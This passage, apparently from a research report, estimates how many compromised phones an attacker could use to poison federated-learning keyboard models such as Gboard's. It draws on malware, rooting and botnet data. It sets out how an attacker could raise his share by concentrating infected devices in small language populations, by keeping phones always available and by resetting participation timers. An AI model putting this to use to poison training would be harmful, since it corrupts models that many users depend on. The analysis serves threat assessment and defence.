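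These papers are not independent estimates, so it would be a mistake to settle on a figure in the middle. Houmansadr is an author of both *Back to the Drawing Board* and the paper by Mozaffari and colleagues, while Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cite *Back to the Drawing Board* in support of much higher limits. The papers with higher figures present no new evidence about how many phones an attacker can control. The lower figures at least come from people in a position to know, but they also need to be checked against actual numbers of devices.

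## How many devices does a given share stand for?

A malicious share of 0.1% means ten phones in a population of 10,000 and a million in a population of a billion. The table lists the number of compromised clients for each share that researchers have proposed or tested.

| Malicious share M | 10,000 clients | 1 million clients | 100 million clients | 1 billion clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
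| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 50% | 5,000 | 500,000 | 50 million | 500 million |

The same 10,000 phones are 1% of a million clients and 0.01% of 100 million. Two researchers whose estimates of the compromised share differ by a factor of 100 may therefore assume the same attacker and disagree only about the population size.

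### Devices, downloads and users

The largest possible populations are whole platforms. In 2021 Google announced three billion active Android devices, half a billion more than in 2019, according to KitGuru's *Android surpasses 3 billion active devices milestone*. TechRepublic's *Google Warns Over 1 Billion Android Phones Are Now at Risk* allows a rough check. It reports that about 42% of Android devices, or over a billion, ran Android 12 or older in December 2025, which implies a total of at least about 2.4 billion.

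MacRumors' *Apple Reaches 2.5 Billion Active Devices* (2026) reports that Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, up from 2.35 billion a year earlier. This total includes devices other than phones. 9to5Google's *Google Pixel finally made up its own tiny little slice* cites Counterpoint Research estimates that iPhones made up just under a quarter of all active smartphones in 2025 and Samsung phones just under a fifth, with more than a billion of each. The Samsung estimates imply a total of more than five billion active smartphones.

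An app's population is harder to count. Gboard has passed 10 billion downloads, about twice the number of active smartphones, according to Android Central's *Gboard hits 10 billion downloads*. People download it again when they replace a phone, and 9to5Google notes that it also runs on watches and televisions. In mid-2026, AppGoblin's *Gboard* page, an outside source, estimated 13.4 billion installs but only about 1.3 billion monthly active users.

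Dividing by downloads instead of active users would make an attacker's share look ten times smaller than it is. An attacker who controlled 1.3 million phones with Gboard would have 0.1% of its active users but only 0.01% of its installs. Shejwalkar and colleagues avoid this mistake because they use a figure of one billion, which is close to the estimate of active users.

### The phones that train one model

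Even the number of active users is far too high an estimate of how many devices train most models. Bonawitz and colleagues designed Google's server to handle task populations from tens of devices, during development, to hundreds of millions. In 2019 the system had about 10 million daily active devices across several applications, and at most about 10,000 took part at once.

The best published population figures for individual models come from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Google trained a separate next-word model for each combination of language and country, so a phone set to Spanish in Mexico did not help train the model for Spain. Xu and colleagues estimate the populations but say they can't measure them precisely because phones come and go. The table shows six of these estimates, along with a figure for Japanese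 from Daly and colleagues, who counted the phones that became available at least once during 38 days of training.

| Language and country | Task population | Phones for 0.01% | Phones for 0.1% | Phones for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 83 | 830 | 8,300 |
| English, United Kingdom | 2.38 million | 238 | 2,380 | 23,800 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 421 | 4,210 | 42,100 |
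| English, India | 7.72 million | 772 | 7,720 | 77,200 |
| English, United States | 13 million | 1,300 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 1,660 | 16,600 | 166,000 |
| Japanese | 35.5 million | 3,550 | 35,500 | 355,000 |

Xu and colleagues estimate twelve populations in all. Together they contain at most about 77 million phones, less than 8% of a billion.

No single model in the table trains on anything like a billion phones, which weakens the objection by Shejwalkar and colleagues that 25% of clients would mean 250 million phones. For Brazilian Portuguese, 25% would be about 4.2 million phones, and for European Portuguese about 208,000. Both are still very many phones to hijack, but the second is less than a thousandth of 250 million.

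### Which of the attacker's devices count

An attacker needs devices that belong to the task population, and most of the devices he controls may not. If he controls C devices in total, and a fraction p of them belong to a task population of N devices, then

M = Cp / N

Suppose an attacker controls 100,000 devices, and 2% of them are phones that train the European Portuguese model. Only those 2,000 phones count toward M, which is 2,000 / 830,000, or about 0.24%. The other 98,000 devices have no effect on this model, although they may help the attacker target other models.

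Several conditions reduce p. A phone has to meet the model's requirements for language, country, memory and software version and pass any attestation check, and its owner must not have opted out of training. A hijacked television would probably be ineligible even with Gboard installed, because Bonawitz and colleagues say that Google limited its training software to certain phones.

The formula applies to compromised clients. Fake clients enlarge the population, so an attacker who adds F of them to a population of N has a share of F / (N + F).

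### Small populations and concentrated infections

An attacker gains a larger share by choosing a model with a small population only if his phones are concentrated in that population.

Imagine malware that spreads at random over all A devices that run an app. A task population of N devices then contains a fraction N/A of the infected ones, so p = N/A and

M = C · (N/A) / N = C / A

N cancels out, so the attacker's share of any one language group is, on average, the same as his share of the whole app. The argument about 250 million phones is therefore partly right, since an attacker whose malware spread evenly over Gboard's users would have to infect a quarter of them all to hold a quarter of the Portuguese group.

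The result changes if p is larger than N/A. An illustrative attacker with 10,000 phones holds 0.001% of an app with a billion users. In a language group of one million people, his share depends on where the phones are:

| Location of the 10,000 phones | Phones in the group | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Spread at random over all users | about 10 | 0.001% |
| One tenth in the group | 1,000 | 0.1% |
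| Half in the group | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| All in the group | 10,000 | 1% |

Concentrating all the compromised devices in one population raises the attacker's share a thousandfold with no new infections. With 10,000 phones, an attacker could hold 1.2% of the European Portuguese device population but only 0.06% of the Brazilian one.

Some concentration is likely in practice. A malicious app with a Portuguese description will mostly attract people who read Portuguese, and Portugal's phones are a small part of that audience. An attacker with full control of a phone might also be able to change its language and so move it to another task population, although the country may be harder to fake. An attacker who can only insert text through an ordinary app can't change either.

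In a very small population, as in a small simulation, a single phone can be a sizeable share. If malware infects 0.001% of phones at random, about 90% of populations of 10,000 will contain no infected phone, and most of the rest will have exactly one, or 0.01%. The infected share averages 0.001% across many such populations, but no single one can have that share. This matters little for Gboard's published models, where 0.001% of even the smallest population is about eight phones, but it would matter for a new app with a few thousand users.

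### Phones that are always available

An attacker gains an advantage if his phones are always charging, idle and on Wi-Fi. If he owns them, he can leave them plugged in. If he hijacked them with malware, he can't move them to a charger, although he might be able to make the software report that they are charging.

If his phones are always available and honest phones are available a fraction a of the time, his share of the phones available at a given moment is

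M / (M + (1 − M) · a)

For example, let M be 0.1% and suppose that 40% of honest phones are available at night and 10% during the day. These percentages are illustrative, but Bonawitz and colleagues observed a similar fourfold swing in participation. The attacker would then have about 0.25% of the available phones at night and 1% during the day, because fewer honest phones are available then.

Daly and colleagues confirm that in Google's older system, phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. In the Japanese training run, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it, for instance because someone unplugged the phone. An attacker with 8,500 phones that all contributed would have had 0.02% of the available phones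 but 0.1% of those that contributed.

Limited Wi-Fi access has a similar effect in whole countries. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. A task there may have many honest users but few who take part in training, which helps an attacker who has Wi-Fi.

### Limits on taking part repeatedly

In Google's older system, even a phone that was always available couldn't contribute to every round, because a timer made it wait before taking part again. Xu and colleagues report waits of 48 to 144 hours for the models they trained.

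Google introduced the timer because differential privacy protects users better when each phone contributes rarely and at long intervals, but the timer also limits an attacker.

The published figures make it possible to calculate how much. Suppose the training lasts R rounds with n phones each, and no phone can contribute more than L times. The average phone contributes Rn/N times, so an attacker's phone can contribute at most

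L / (Rn/N) = LN / (Rn)

times the average. Xu and colleagues give all the numbers for thirteen next-word models. They set a minimum of 6,500 phones per round, far more than the few hundred that were typical in 2019. The next table shows the calculation for five models.

| Model | Timer | Rounds | Average contributions per phone | Most that one phone could make | Attacker's maximum advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
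| Spanish, Spain | 144 hours | 1,900 | 2.9 | 3 | 1.0 times |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 48 hours | 530 | 4.2 | 8 | 1.9 times |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 144 hours | 3,600 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.1 times |
| English, United States | 48 hours | 2,800 | 1.4 | 7 | 5.0 times |
| English, India | 96 hours | 1,290 | 1.1 | 6 | 5.5 times |

These five include the lowest and highest results among the thirteen models. An attacker with 0.1% of the phones could therefore supply at most about 0.55% of the updates, and for the Spanish model hardly more than 0.1%. The attacker would reach the maximum only if the server picked each of his phones almost as soon as its timer ran out, so his real advantage would usually be smaller. The calculation also depends on the accuracy of the population estimates.

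The Japanese run allowed a larger advantage. Its 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones provided 19.5 million places for 35.5 million available phones, so the average phone contributed about 0.55 times. If the timer was set to 144 hours, a phone could have contributed at most seven times in 38 days, almost 13 times the average. A timer does less to equalise participation in a large population because most honest phones never take part. The attacker would also need many more phones to start with the same share.

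All of this assumes that the attacker's phones obey the timer. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes the general method, in which each client records when it last took part and checks for itself whether enough time has passed. Xu and colleagues say that their privacy guarantee covers "well-behaved clients". The server can't easily check whether a phone obeys the timer, because Google wanted phones to take part anonymously and so did not tie them to a user's identity.

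The timer therefore restrains a data poisoner, but a model poisoner might be able to reset it. A model poisoner might also get around what Bonawitz and colleagues call pace steering, in which the server suggests when each phone should reconnect. An unmodified phone tries to comply, but a modified one could reconnect sooner. Attestation may catch the modification. If it doesn't, the limits in the table no longer apply, and a model poisoner could supply a much larger share of the updates than a data poisoner with the same small number of phones.

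### One upload per phone

Google's newer system, in which phones upload encrypted data for training on its servers, removes most of this advantage. For the Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and then started training. The program on the server decided when to use each upload and used them all about equally often, so a phone gained no advantage from being left on its charger for a month.

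For an English model with 11.8 million uploads, one phone could contribute at most eight times in 5,000 rounds under the older system, and at most three times under the new one. With 6,500 places per round, those rounds have room for each upload about 2.8 times, so an attacker's phone can hardly contribute more often than average.

The relevant population in this system is the phones that upload before training starts. Daly and colleagues report that most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data. A data poisoner can make sure that his phones have suitable data, so his share of the uploads could be somewhat larger than his share of the available phones. For the Japanese model, he would need about 17,800 phones to upload for a share of 0.1%, and about 178,000 for 1%, assuming that the server accepts only one upload from each phone.

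The attacker would also need the phones within those six days. In the older system, he had to keep control of his phones for weeks to influence the whole training run. In the newer one, each phone only has to hold the poisoned data when it uploads, so the attack can still succeed if the phone's owner removes the malware the next morning. The number of phones infected at about the same time therefore matters more than how long each infection lasts.

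## How many phones are infected or rooted at any one time?

Published estimates of the share of phones with malware range from 0.0009% to about 11%, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The best guide to how many are infected at any one time is Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019), which reports that 0.45% of Android devices had a harmful app in 2018. One attacker could expect to control a much smaller share, because this figure combines the victims of every malware operator and most malware can't interfere with another app's training software.

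### Early measurements

In *The Core of the Matter*, Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) looked for infected phones in the traffic of a large US mobile carrier. Before a phone contacts a server, it looks up the server's address in the domain name system. Lever and colleagues searched these lookups, from 21 days between April and June 2012, for 19 domains that known Android malware used, for example to receive commands or deliver stolen data. Of about 380 million mobile devices in the records, 3,492 (about 0.0009%) had requested one of these domains.

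The 380 million figure counts a phone once for each day it was in use, because the carrier's records did not link a device from one day to the next. A phone in use on all 21 days counts 21 times. On an average day there were about 18 million devices, of which about 166 contacted a malware domain. Malware that contacted its server once a week would appear in the daily count on only one day in seven. Requests over Wi-Fi and malware not yet discovered would not appear at all.

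The same traffic gives a much higher rate if contact with any server with a bad reputation counts as infection. More than 8% of devices contacted such a server, roughly 9,000 times the share that contacted a known mobile malware domain. The rate was 8.8% for Apple devices and 8.2% for the others. But a server could have a bad reputation because of phishing or Windows malware, so contact with one doesn't show that the phone was infected.

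In 2015, Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah reported that security threats affected 0.17% of mobile devices on a large US carrier's network, almost 200 times the earlier figure. They used records of the traffic's contents and logs of security alerts.

*The Company You Keep* (Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues, 2013) used data from the phones themselves. It covered 55,278 Android devices whose owners used Carat, an app that gives battery-saving advice. From March to October 2013, Carat recorded which apps were running, and the researchers compared each app's name, version and developer signature with lists of known malware. The infection rate was 0.28% using one list and 0.26% using another.

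The two rates do little to confirm each other, because they refer to almost entirely different phones. The first list matched 154 devices and the second matched 144, but only 13 devices were matched by both. One of the most frequent matches was Superuser, a rooting app that owners often install deliberately. When Truong and colleagues ignored names and versions and matched only developer signatures, the rate for all their lists combined rose to 37%. This was far too high, because some developers of harmless apps used the same publicly available signing keys as malware authors. Apps signed with one such key were on 8,188 devices, only 11 of which had an app known to be malicious.

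### Encounters with unwanted apps

The highest recent estimate comes from *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020), which analysed records from about 12 million Android devices whose owners used a large security company's product between June and September 2019. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four scanners flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that runs many companies' malware scanners.

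By this definition, 18.3% of devices encountered an unwanted app during the four months. The share was 24.3% when only two scanners had to flag an app and 10.0% when fourteen did. "Unwanted" also includes nuisance programs, such as those with aggressive advertising. Malware alone reached 11.2% of devices.

The encounter rates can include devices with no lasting infection, because a device counted even if its owner removed the malware as soon as the security product asked them to. On the other hand, Kotzias and colleagues had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as harmless, so they regard their rates as lower bounds.

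The length of an infection makes a large difference. If a fraction E of phones become infected once during a period of T days, and each infection lasts d days, the average share infected at any one time is about

E · d / T

For malware, E was 11.2% and T was 122 days. The study does not report d, so the next table shows three possibilities.

| How long each infection lasts | Average share of phones infected at one time |
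|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.09% |
| 7 days | 0.6% |
| 30 days | 2.8% |

With an encounter rate of 11.2%, the share of phones infected at any one time could therefore be well below 1% if owners or security software remove the malware within about a week.

### Google's rates

Google can measure far more phones than any outside researcher can because its malware scanner, Play Protect, runs on more than two billion devices. Google reports how often a routine full-device scan finds a potentially harmful app, a category that includes trojans, spyware and phishing apps.

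In 2018, this rate was 0.08% for devices that installed apps only from Google Play and 0.68% for those that also installed apps from elsewhere (sideloading). The rate for all devices was 0.45%, down from 0.56% in 2017. If Google averaged all three 2018 rates in the same way, about six in ten devices must have sideloaded apps.

Google's method leaves out some infected phones. If Play Protect warns a user about an app and the user installs it anyway, Google no longer counts that installation. This is reasonable for a rooting tool that the owner wants, but it also excludes phones whose owners were fooled by malware and dismissed the warning. Google widened its count in 2018 to include click fraud apps, which secretly simulate clicks on advertisements. That change raised the US rate from 0.4% to 0.5%.

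The newer data don't provide a replacement for the 0.45% figure. Google's *Android ecosystem security* page has a series that continues into 2024, but its main chart covers only harmful apps from Google Play, so it excludes phones infected by sideloaded apps.

In its latest announcements, Google reports the number of malicious apps rather than the number of infected phones. It identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside its store in 2025, up from more than 13 million in 2024. The number of apps can double without the number of infected phones doubling, because malware authors can produce thousands of variants of one program, and many may reach few phones or none. Better scanning also increases the count.

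The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | Devices and period | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and colleagues | US carrier, about 18 million devices a day, 21 days in 2012 | contact with a known mobile malware domain that day | 0.0009% |
| Truong and colleagues | 55,278 Android devices, March to October 2013 | running an app on a malware list | 0.26% or 0.28% |
| Raghuramu and colleagues | US carrier, published in 2015 | signs of a security threat in traffic or alerts | 0.17% |
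| Google | Android devices with Play Protect, 2018 | harmful app found by a routine scan | 0.45% |
| Kotzias and colleagues | 12 million Android devices, June to September 2019 | any encounter with malware | 11.2% |

### Whose phones, and who is counting?

Most of these samples cover only people who chose a particular product. Customers of a security company may be more careful than average, or they may have bought the product because they suspected an infection. Carat's users wanted longer battery life, and malware can drain a battery, so infected phones may be overrepresented among them. Google's sample avoids this problem but excludes phones that lack Google's services, as many in China do. That exclusion matters little for a model trained through Gboard.

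Security companies benefit if customers believe that malware is common. Truong and colleagues cite a press release claiming that malware infected 32.8 million Android devices in 2012, which they calculate to be 4.3% of the total, and a 2013 estimate of 2.61% by Lookout, a mobile security company. These figures are about sixteen and ten times their own result, although adware accounted for more than half of Lookout's. Two of the 2019 study's three authors also worked for a security company, NortonLifeLock, but they published their criteria and also used other companies' scanners. Google, by contrast, benefits if people believe that Android and its app store are safe, and outsiders can't inspect its scans.

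Infection rates also vary between countries. In 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.65% of devices in India, 0.5% in the United States and 0.23% in Brazil. *Introducing the Android Ecosystem Security Transparency Report* (Woloz and Liderman, 2018) reports that South Korea had the lowest rate among the ten largest Android markets, at 0.1%. Most of the common harmful apps in India were trojans, backdoors or programs that downloaded more malware, while eight of the top ten in the United States were tools that users wanted or click-fraud apps that mainly harmed advertisers.

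In 2018, the infection rate was 0.65% on phones running Android 5 and 0.18% on those running Android 9. Google credits better security, but people with the newest version had also spent less time with it in which to install something harmful. Either way, if a training task accepts only phones with enough memory and recent software, those phones may have a lower infection rate than phones in the country as a whole.

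### Rooted and jailbroken phones

Model poisoning is easier on a phone that has been rooted (Android) or jailbroken (iOS). Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) reports that one in 400 Android devices (0.25%) is rooted and one in 2,500 iOS devices (0.04%) is jailbroken.

These figures come from devices that run Zimperium's security software, and the company sells root detection to businesses. The combined rate of 0.1% implies that iOS devices make up roughly half of the sample or more, while iPhones are only about a quarter of smartphones worldwide. Employers may also forbid rooting, in which case the rate among private phones would be higher.

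Software detects rooting by looking for traces such as altered system files or disabled security controls. Developers of rooting tools try to remove these traces. Magisk, one of the most popular tools, gives the user full control without changing the system partition, where Android stores its own files. It can also hide from apps that refuse to run on rooted phones. APatch changes the kernel, the core of the operating system, while it is running in memory. If rooting is hidden well enough, the phone will not be counted in the 0.25%, and it might also pass a federated learning server's attestation check.

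Most rooted phones are not under an attacker's control. Zimperium says that mainly power users root their phones, to customise them. According to SC Media's *Rooted jailbroken mobile devices pose security risk to organizations*, surveillance tools and criminals also root phones covertly, but the overall rates do not separate these cases. If 0.25% of Gboard's roughly 1.3 billion monthly users had rooted phones, there would be more than three million such users. Each might be able to forge an update from their own phone, but an attack using all these phones would require millions of strangers to cooperate.

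Rooted phones are easier targets, however. Zimperium reports that malware attacks are 3.5 times as frequent on them as on ordinary phones. It also reports 3,000 times as many cases of file-system compromise, but this comparison is less informative because rooting can itself change system files.

Roughly one phone in 25,000 may be both rooted by its owner and infected. If malware is present on 0.45% of ordinary phones and is 3.5 times as common on rooted ones, it affects about 1.6% of rooted phones. Rooted phones are 0.25% of the total, so about 0.004% of all phones are both rooted and infected. Only the order of magnitude is useful, because the inputs come from different years and samples, and attacks per device are not the same as infected devices. Malware on these phones would still need to gain root privileges.

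### From all infections to one attacker's share

To get from an infection rate to a malicious share, we also need to know how many of the infected phones belong to one attacker and what his malware can do. If P is the share of the task population with malware, s is the attacker's share of those infected phones, and q is the fraction of his phones on which he can carry out the poisoning, then

M = P · s · q

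The next table applies Google's national rates from 2018 to three of the populations that Xu and colleagues estimated for Gboard. It assumes that every infected phone could poison the training data, so q is 1.

| Task population | Phones | Phones with any harmful app | Share of infections needed for M = 0.01% | Share of infections needed for M = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, India | 7.72 million | about 50,000 | 1.5% | 15% |
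| English, United States | 13 million | about 65,000 | 2% | 20% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | about 38,000 | 4.3% | 43% |

An attacker would need to control more than two fifths of all infected phones in the Brazilian population to reach 0.1% of that population. Reaching 1% would take more infected phones than any of the three populations had at the 2018 rates.

One malware family can account for a large part of all infections. In the 2019 data from Kotzias and colleagues, the most widespread family, Necro, was on 680,000 of the 1.4 million devices that encountered malware. The next-largest family was on 225,000, and Triada, which is designed to gain deep control of a phone, was on only 29,000. Several criminals can use the same program, so a family may not have a single operator. So s could be as high as one half, but these figures are not evidence that it usually is.

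Not all malware is suitable for data poisoning. An app built only to click on hidden advertisements can't put text into a keyboard, so its operator would need a way to send it new instructions or install another program. In 2018, backdoors made up 28% of harmful installations from outside Google Play, and programs that download other malware made up 22%. The operators of about half of these installations could therefore probably have given the phone a new task.

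Model poisoning requires much more than an ordinary malicious app, which can't alter Gboard's training program because Android isolates each app in a sandbox. In 2018, harmful apps of all kinds made up 0.92% of installations from outside Google Play. Apps that try to break through restrictions like the sandbox, which Google classifies as "privilege escalation", made up only 0.02%, down from 0.17% in 2017. Google says improvements in Android's security have made privilege escalation difficult.

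If the same proportion applied to infected phones, about 0.01% of all Android devices would have had such an app, counting all operators' victims together. Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed the same percentage as the limit for a single model poisoner. The match is a coincidence, but it suggests that their limit is not too strict for malware that has to break in after the phone is sold.

Preinstalled malware is an exception. It can have special privileges without exploiting any weakness, and the installation figures exclude it. Google warns that one harmful app on even a less popular model can affect hundreds of thousands of users, because the attacker only has to deceive the manufacturer or one of its suppliers. In 2018, Google's checks blocked 242 versions of manufacturers' system software that contained harmful apps.

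An infection rate is a useful rough upper limit on one attacker's share of phones, but the true share could be larger. Scanners miss some malware, and an attacker with a new way into phones can infect more than those already infected. He could also concentrate his victims in one language group, where the national average would be a poor guide to his share.

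## How many Android devices has a single operator controlled?

Agent Smith, the largest phone campaign covered here, reached about 25 million devices by 2019, or roughly 1% of the Android devices then in use. Two earlier campaigns, HummingBad and CopyCat, probably also passed 0.1% in 2016. Some newer botnets include millions of devices, but these are mainly TV boxes, few of which would train a phone's keyboard model. The operators used their devices for advertising fraud, renting out home internet connections and flooding websites with traffic, not for poisoning models.

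### Phone campaigns

Check Point's *From HummingBad to Worse* describes Yingmob, a group of 25 people who shared the resources of a legitimate Chinese advertising company. In 2016, Yingmob controlled 10 million devices through its HummingBad malware. According to PhoneArena's *HummingBad malware infects 10 million Android phones*, the malware tried to gain root access and, if that failed, showed fake update notices to trick the owner into granting system-level permissions.

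Estimates of HummingBad's size differ widely. On a download page for its report, Check Point wrote that Yingmob controlled 85 million devices. Tech Wire Asia's *At least 10 million Android devices may be infected by Chinese malware* explains that nearly 85 million devices had a Yingmob app, but only a small percentage of these were harmful. According to SecurityWeek, another security company, Cheetah Mobile, estimated that a trojan called Hummer had infected about 1.2 million devices. Check Point told SecurityWeek that Hummer and HummingBad belong to the same family, so the two companies may have counted different variants.

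CopyCat's count is better supported because it comes from one of the malware's own command servers. Check Point's *How the CopyCat malware infected Android devices around the world* (2017) reports that this server recorded over 14 million infected devices in April and May 2016, and that CopyCat had rooted about 8 million of them. Check Point believed that the operators had other servers. The malware probably spread through phishing and through repackaged copies of popular apps offered outside Google Play.

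On rooted phones, CopyCat inserted code into Zygote, the process from which Android starts every app. The operators could then interfere with any running app, which is the access a model poisoner needs. Their exploits worked on Android 5 and earlier. Fixes already existed, but many owners hadn't installed them.

In 2019, Hazum, He and colleagues at Check Point described Agent Smith, malware that had infected about 25 million devices. It exploited known weaknesses in Android to replace installed apps with malicious versions without any action by the owner. The Next Web (2019) reports that it replaced every installed app on its target list. If the list had included a keyboard that trains a shared model, the operators might have been able to replace the training program without controlling the whole phone. The altered keyboard would still have had to pass attestation.

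Agent Smith's victims were also heavily concentrated, with more than 15 million in India. Check Point says the malware mostly targeted speakers of Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Indonesian through an app store called 9Apps. An operator with such victims would control a larger share of a Hindi keyboard model's population than of all Gboard users.

In later phone cases, the malware was already in the system software when the owner bought the phone. Cybersecurity Help's *Bigpanzi cybercriminal syndicate infected at least 170,000 Android TVs with malware* reports that in 2023 the security company Trend Micro linked millions of such phones to a criminal business called Lemon Group. Geeki's *Milioane de telefoane Android vin cu malware pre-instalat*, a Romanian article on Trend Micro's research, gives a figure of 8.9 million Android devices. That figure comes from the criminals, whom Geeki does not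 name, and they had a reason to exaggerate because they were renting out access. Trend Micro confirmed the malware in phones from at least ten manufacturers and suspected it in phones from 40 more.

The criminals' customers could rent a phone for up to five minutes. That is long enough to insert false text into a keyboard's training data, but probably too short for model poisoning.

The newest phone campaign, Midnight Mimosa, is far smaller in measurements so far. Help Net Security's *Low-cost Android phones are arriving with malware that owners can’t uninstall* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found it on thousands of cheap phones in more than 150 countries. The malware has system-level privileges and can give itself access to Android's accessibility features, which let an app read what the user types and tap through other apps. A data poisoner could use this access.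 Some of the phones are counterfeits that report the model code of a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, so a server can't rely on what a phone reports about itself.

The figure of "thousands" probably understates the campaign's reach, since Bitdefender can count only the devices it observes. Cybernews' *Bargain Android phones ship with preinstalled malware, and users can't delete it* reports that 13 apps on Google Play contained the same malicious code, so some victims may own ordinary phones.

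### TV boxes and similar devices

BADBOX 2.0 is the largest of the recent botnets by Google's count, which was over 10 million devices when Google sued the operators in 2025. The security company HUMAN had estimated over 1 million, according to PC Gamer's *Google begins legal action against BadBox 2.0*. CyberInsider's *BADBOX 2.0 botnet disrupted, over 1 million devices infected* lists the devices as mainly tablets, smart TVs, projectors and other connected products. Tom's Guide's *Over 1 million Android devices infected with password-stealing, pre-installed botnet malware* also mentions smartphones but gives no number for them.

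Some devices already contained the BADBOX 2.0 backdoor when they left the supplier, others downloaded it when first switched on, and others got it through an app that the owner installed from an unofficial store (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). HUMAN and its partners disrupted the botnet in March 2025. They redirected the traffic of hundreds of thousands of infected devices away from its operators, according to TechRadar's *BadBox malware hit after infecting over 500,000 Android devices*.

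Kimwolf spread differently, through residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that Kimwolf's operators used a weakness in these services to reach other Android devices on the same home networks. The research group XLab counted 1.8 million TV boxes, set-top boxes and tablets, according to ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). The security company Synthient later estimated more than 2 million, according to Hackread's *Millions of Android Powered TVs and Streaming Devices Infected by Kimwolf Botnet*.

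Kimwolf also shrank quickly. After Synthient published its research in January 2026, dozens of proxy services fixed the weakness, and the botnet broke into much smaller pieces.

### XCPE, the newest case

On 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* reported that Google and its partners had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google has "high confidence" that Videostrong Technology, a set-top box manufacturer in Shenzhen, deliberately built the backdoor and operated it for profit. Videostrong sold access to other criminals and loaded their programs onto its customers' devices.

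The backdoor, x.cpe, had system-level access. *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that it could install apps silently, run commands and capture the screen, and that it switched off Google Play Protect's app checks before installing anything. According to *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026), the main component reinstalled itself from a protected part of the storage at the next restart if an owner deleted it.

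Earlier TV-box botnets mostly used devices that Google had never approved, but Cybernews' *Certified Android TV maker Videostrong backdoored its own devices* reports that Videostrong sold Google-certified ones. The company passed Google's security tests by disguising its code and loading the malware after a device first started. Certification therefore didn't guarantee that a device was free of malware, although Google has since tightened its checks.

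TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise unit, separately counted 1,472,554 infected devices of 206 models between 3 June and 1 October 2026. Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most, while the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada had about 26,000 to 42,000 each. TrendAI considers its total a minimum, and Synthient's founder told Krebs on Security that Google's figure of 1.3 million was "highly conservative".

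Google also expects the operation to cut off at least 10 million devices outside XCPE. Videostrong's criminal customers had infected these devices by other routes, and Google shut down the servers behind more than a dozen of these customers' malware families. Attributing all 10 million devices to one operator would therefore be wrong. If twelve operators had controlled equal numbers, each would have had about 830,000.

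Google and its partners took control of XCPE's servers in late October. Google then banned Videostrong from making certified devices. But the backdoor remains in the firmware. *Google Takes Down Global Android Botnet*, from invidis, reports TrendAI's view that, short of replacing the boxes, only the manufacturer or the platform can fix them.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Devices | Count and who made it | How the malware got in | System-level control | How it ended |
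|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBad, 2016 | mainly phones | 10 million, Check Point | rooting exploits or fake update notices | yes | still active when Check Point reported it |
| CopyCat, 2016 | mainly phones | 14 million, Check Point | repackaged apps and phishing | yes, on about 8 million | Google says it quelled the campaign |
| Agent Smith, 2019 | mainly phones | 25 million, Hazum and colleagues | apps from 9Apps | could replace installed apps | Google Play had no malicious apps left |
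| Pre-infected phones, 2023 | mainly phones | 8.9 million, the criminals' own claim | system software, before sale | probably | no general fix when Trend Micro reported it |
| Midnight Mimosa, 2026 | cheap phones | thousands, Bitdefender | firmware and some apps | yes, where preinstalled | most owners can't remove it |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | TVs, tablets, projectors | over 1 million, HUMAN; over 10 million, Google | before sale, at first start or through apps | could load any program | partial disruption, then a lawsuit |
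| Kimwolf, 2025 to 2026 | TV boxes, tablets | 1.8 million, XLab; over 2 million, Synthient | weakness in proxy services | unclear | broke into smaller botnets |
| XCPE, 2026 | mostly TV boxes | over 1.3 million, Google Threat Intelligence Group; 1.47 million, TrendAI | firmware, by the manufacturer | yes | Google and partners shut down the servers |

### What share of all Android devices?

Google reported 2.5 billion active Android devices in 2019 and three billion in 2021. The 2016 total can only be estimated roughly, at 1.75 billion. This assumes steady growth to the 2019 total from about 760 million in 2012, a number implied by figures from Truong and colleagues. Dividing the number of devices an operator controlled in 2016 by the larger 2019 total gives a minimum share.

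| Case | Devices | Android total used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HummingBad | 10 million | 1.75 billion | 0.57% (at least 0.4%) |
| CopyCat, all infected devices | 14 million | 1.75 billion | 0.8% (at least 0.56%) |
| CopyCat, rooted devices only | 8 million | 1.75 billion | 0.46% (at least 0.32%) |
| Agent Smith | 25 million | 2.5 billion | 1.0% |
| Pre-infected phones, criminals' claim | 8.9 million | 3 billion | 0.30% |
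| BADBOX 2.0, Google's count | 10 million | 3 billion | 0.33% |
| BADBOX 2.0, HUMAN's count | 1 million | 3 billion | 0.03% |
| Kimwolf | 2 million | 3 billion | 0.07% |
| XCPE | 1.3 to 1.47 million | 3 billion | 0.04% to 0.05% |

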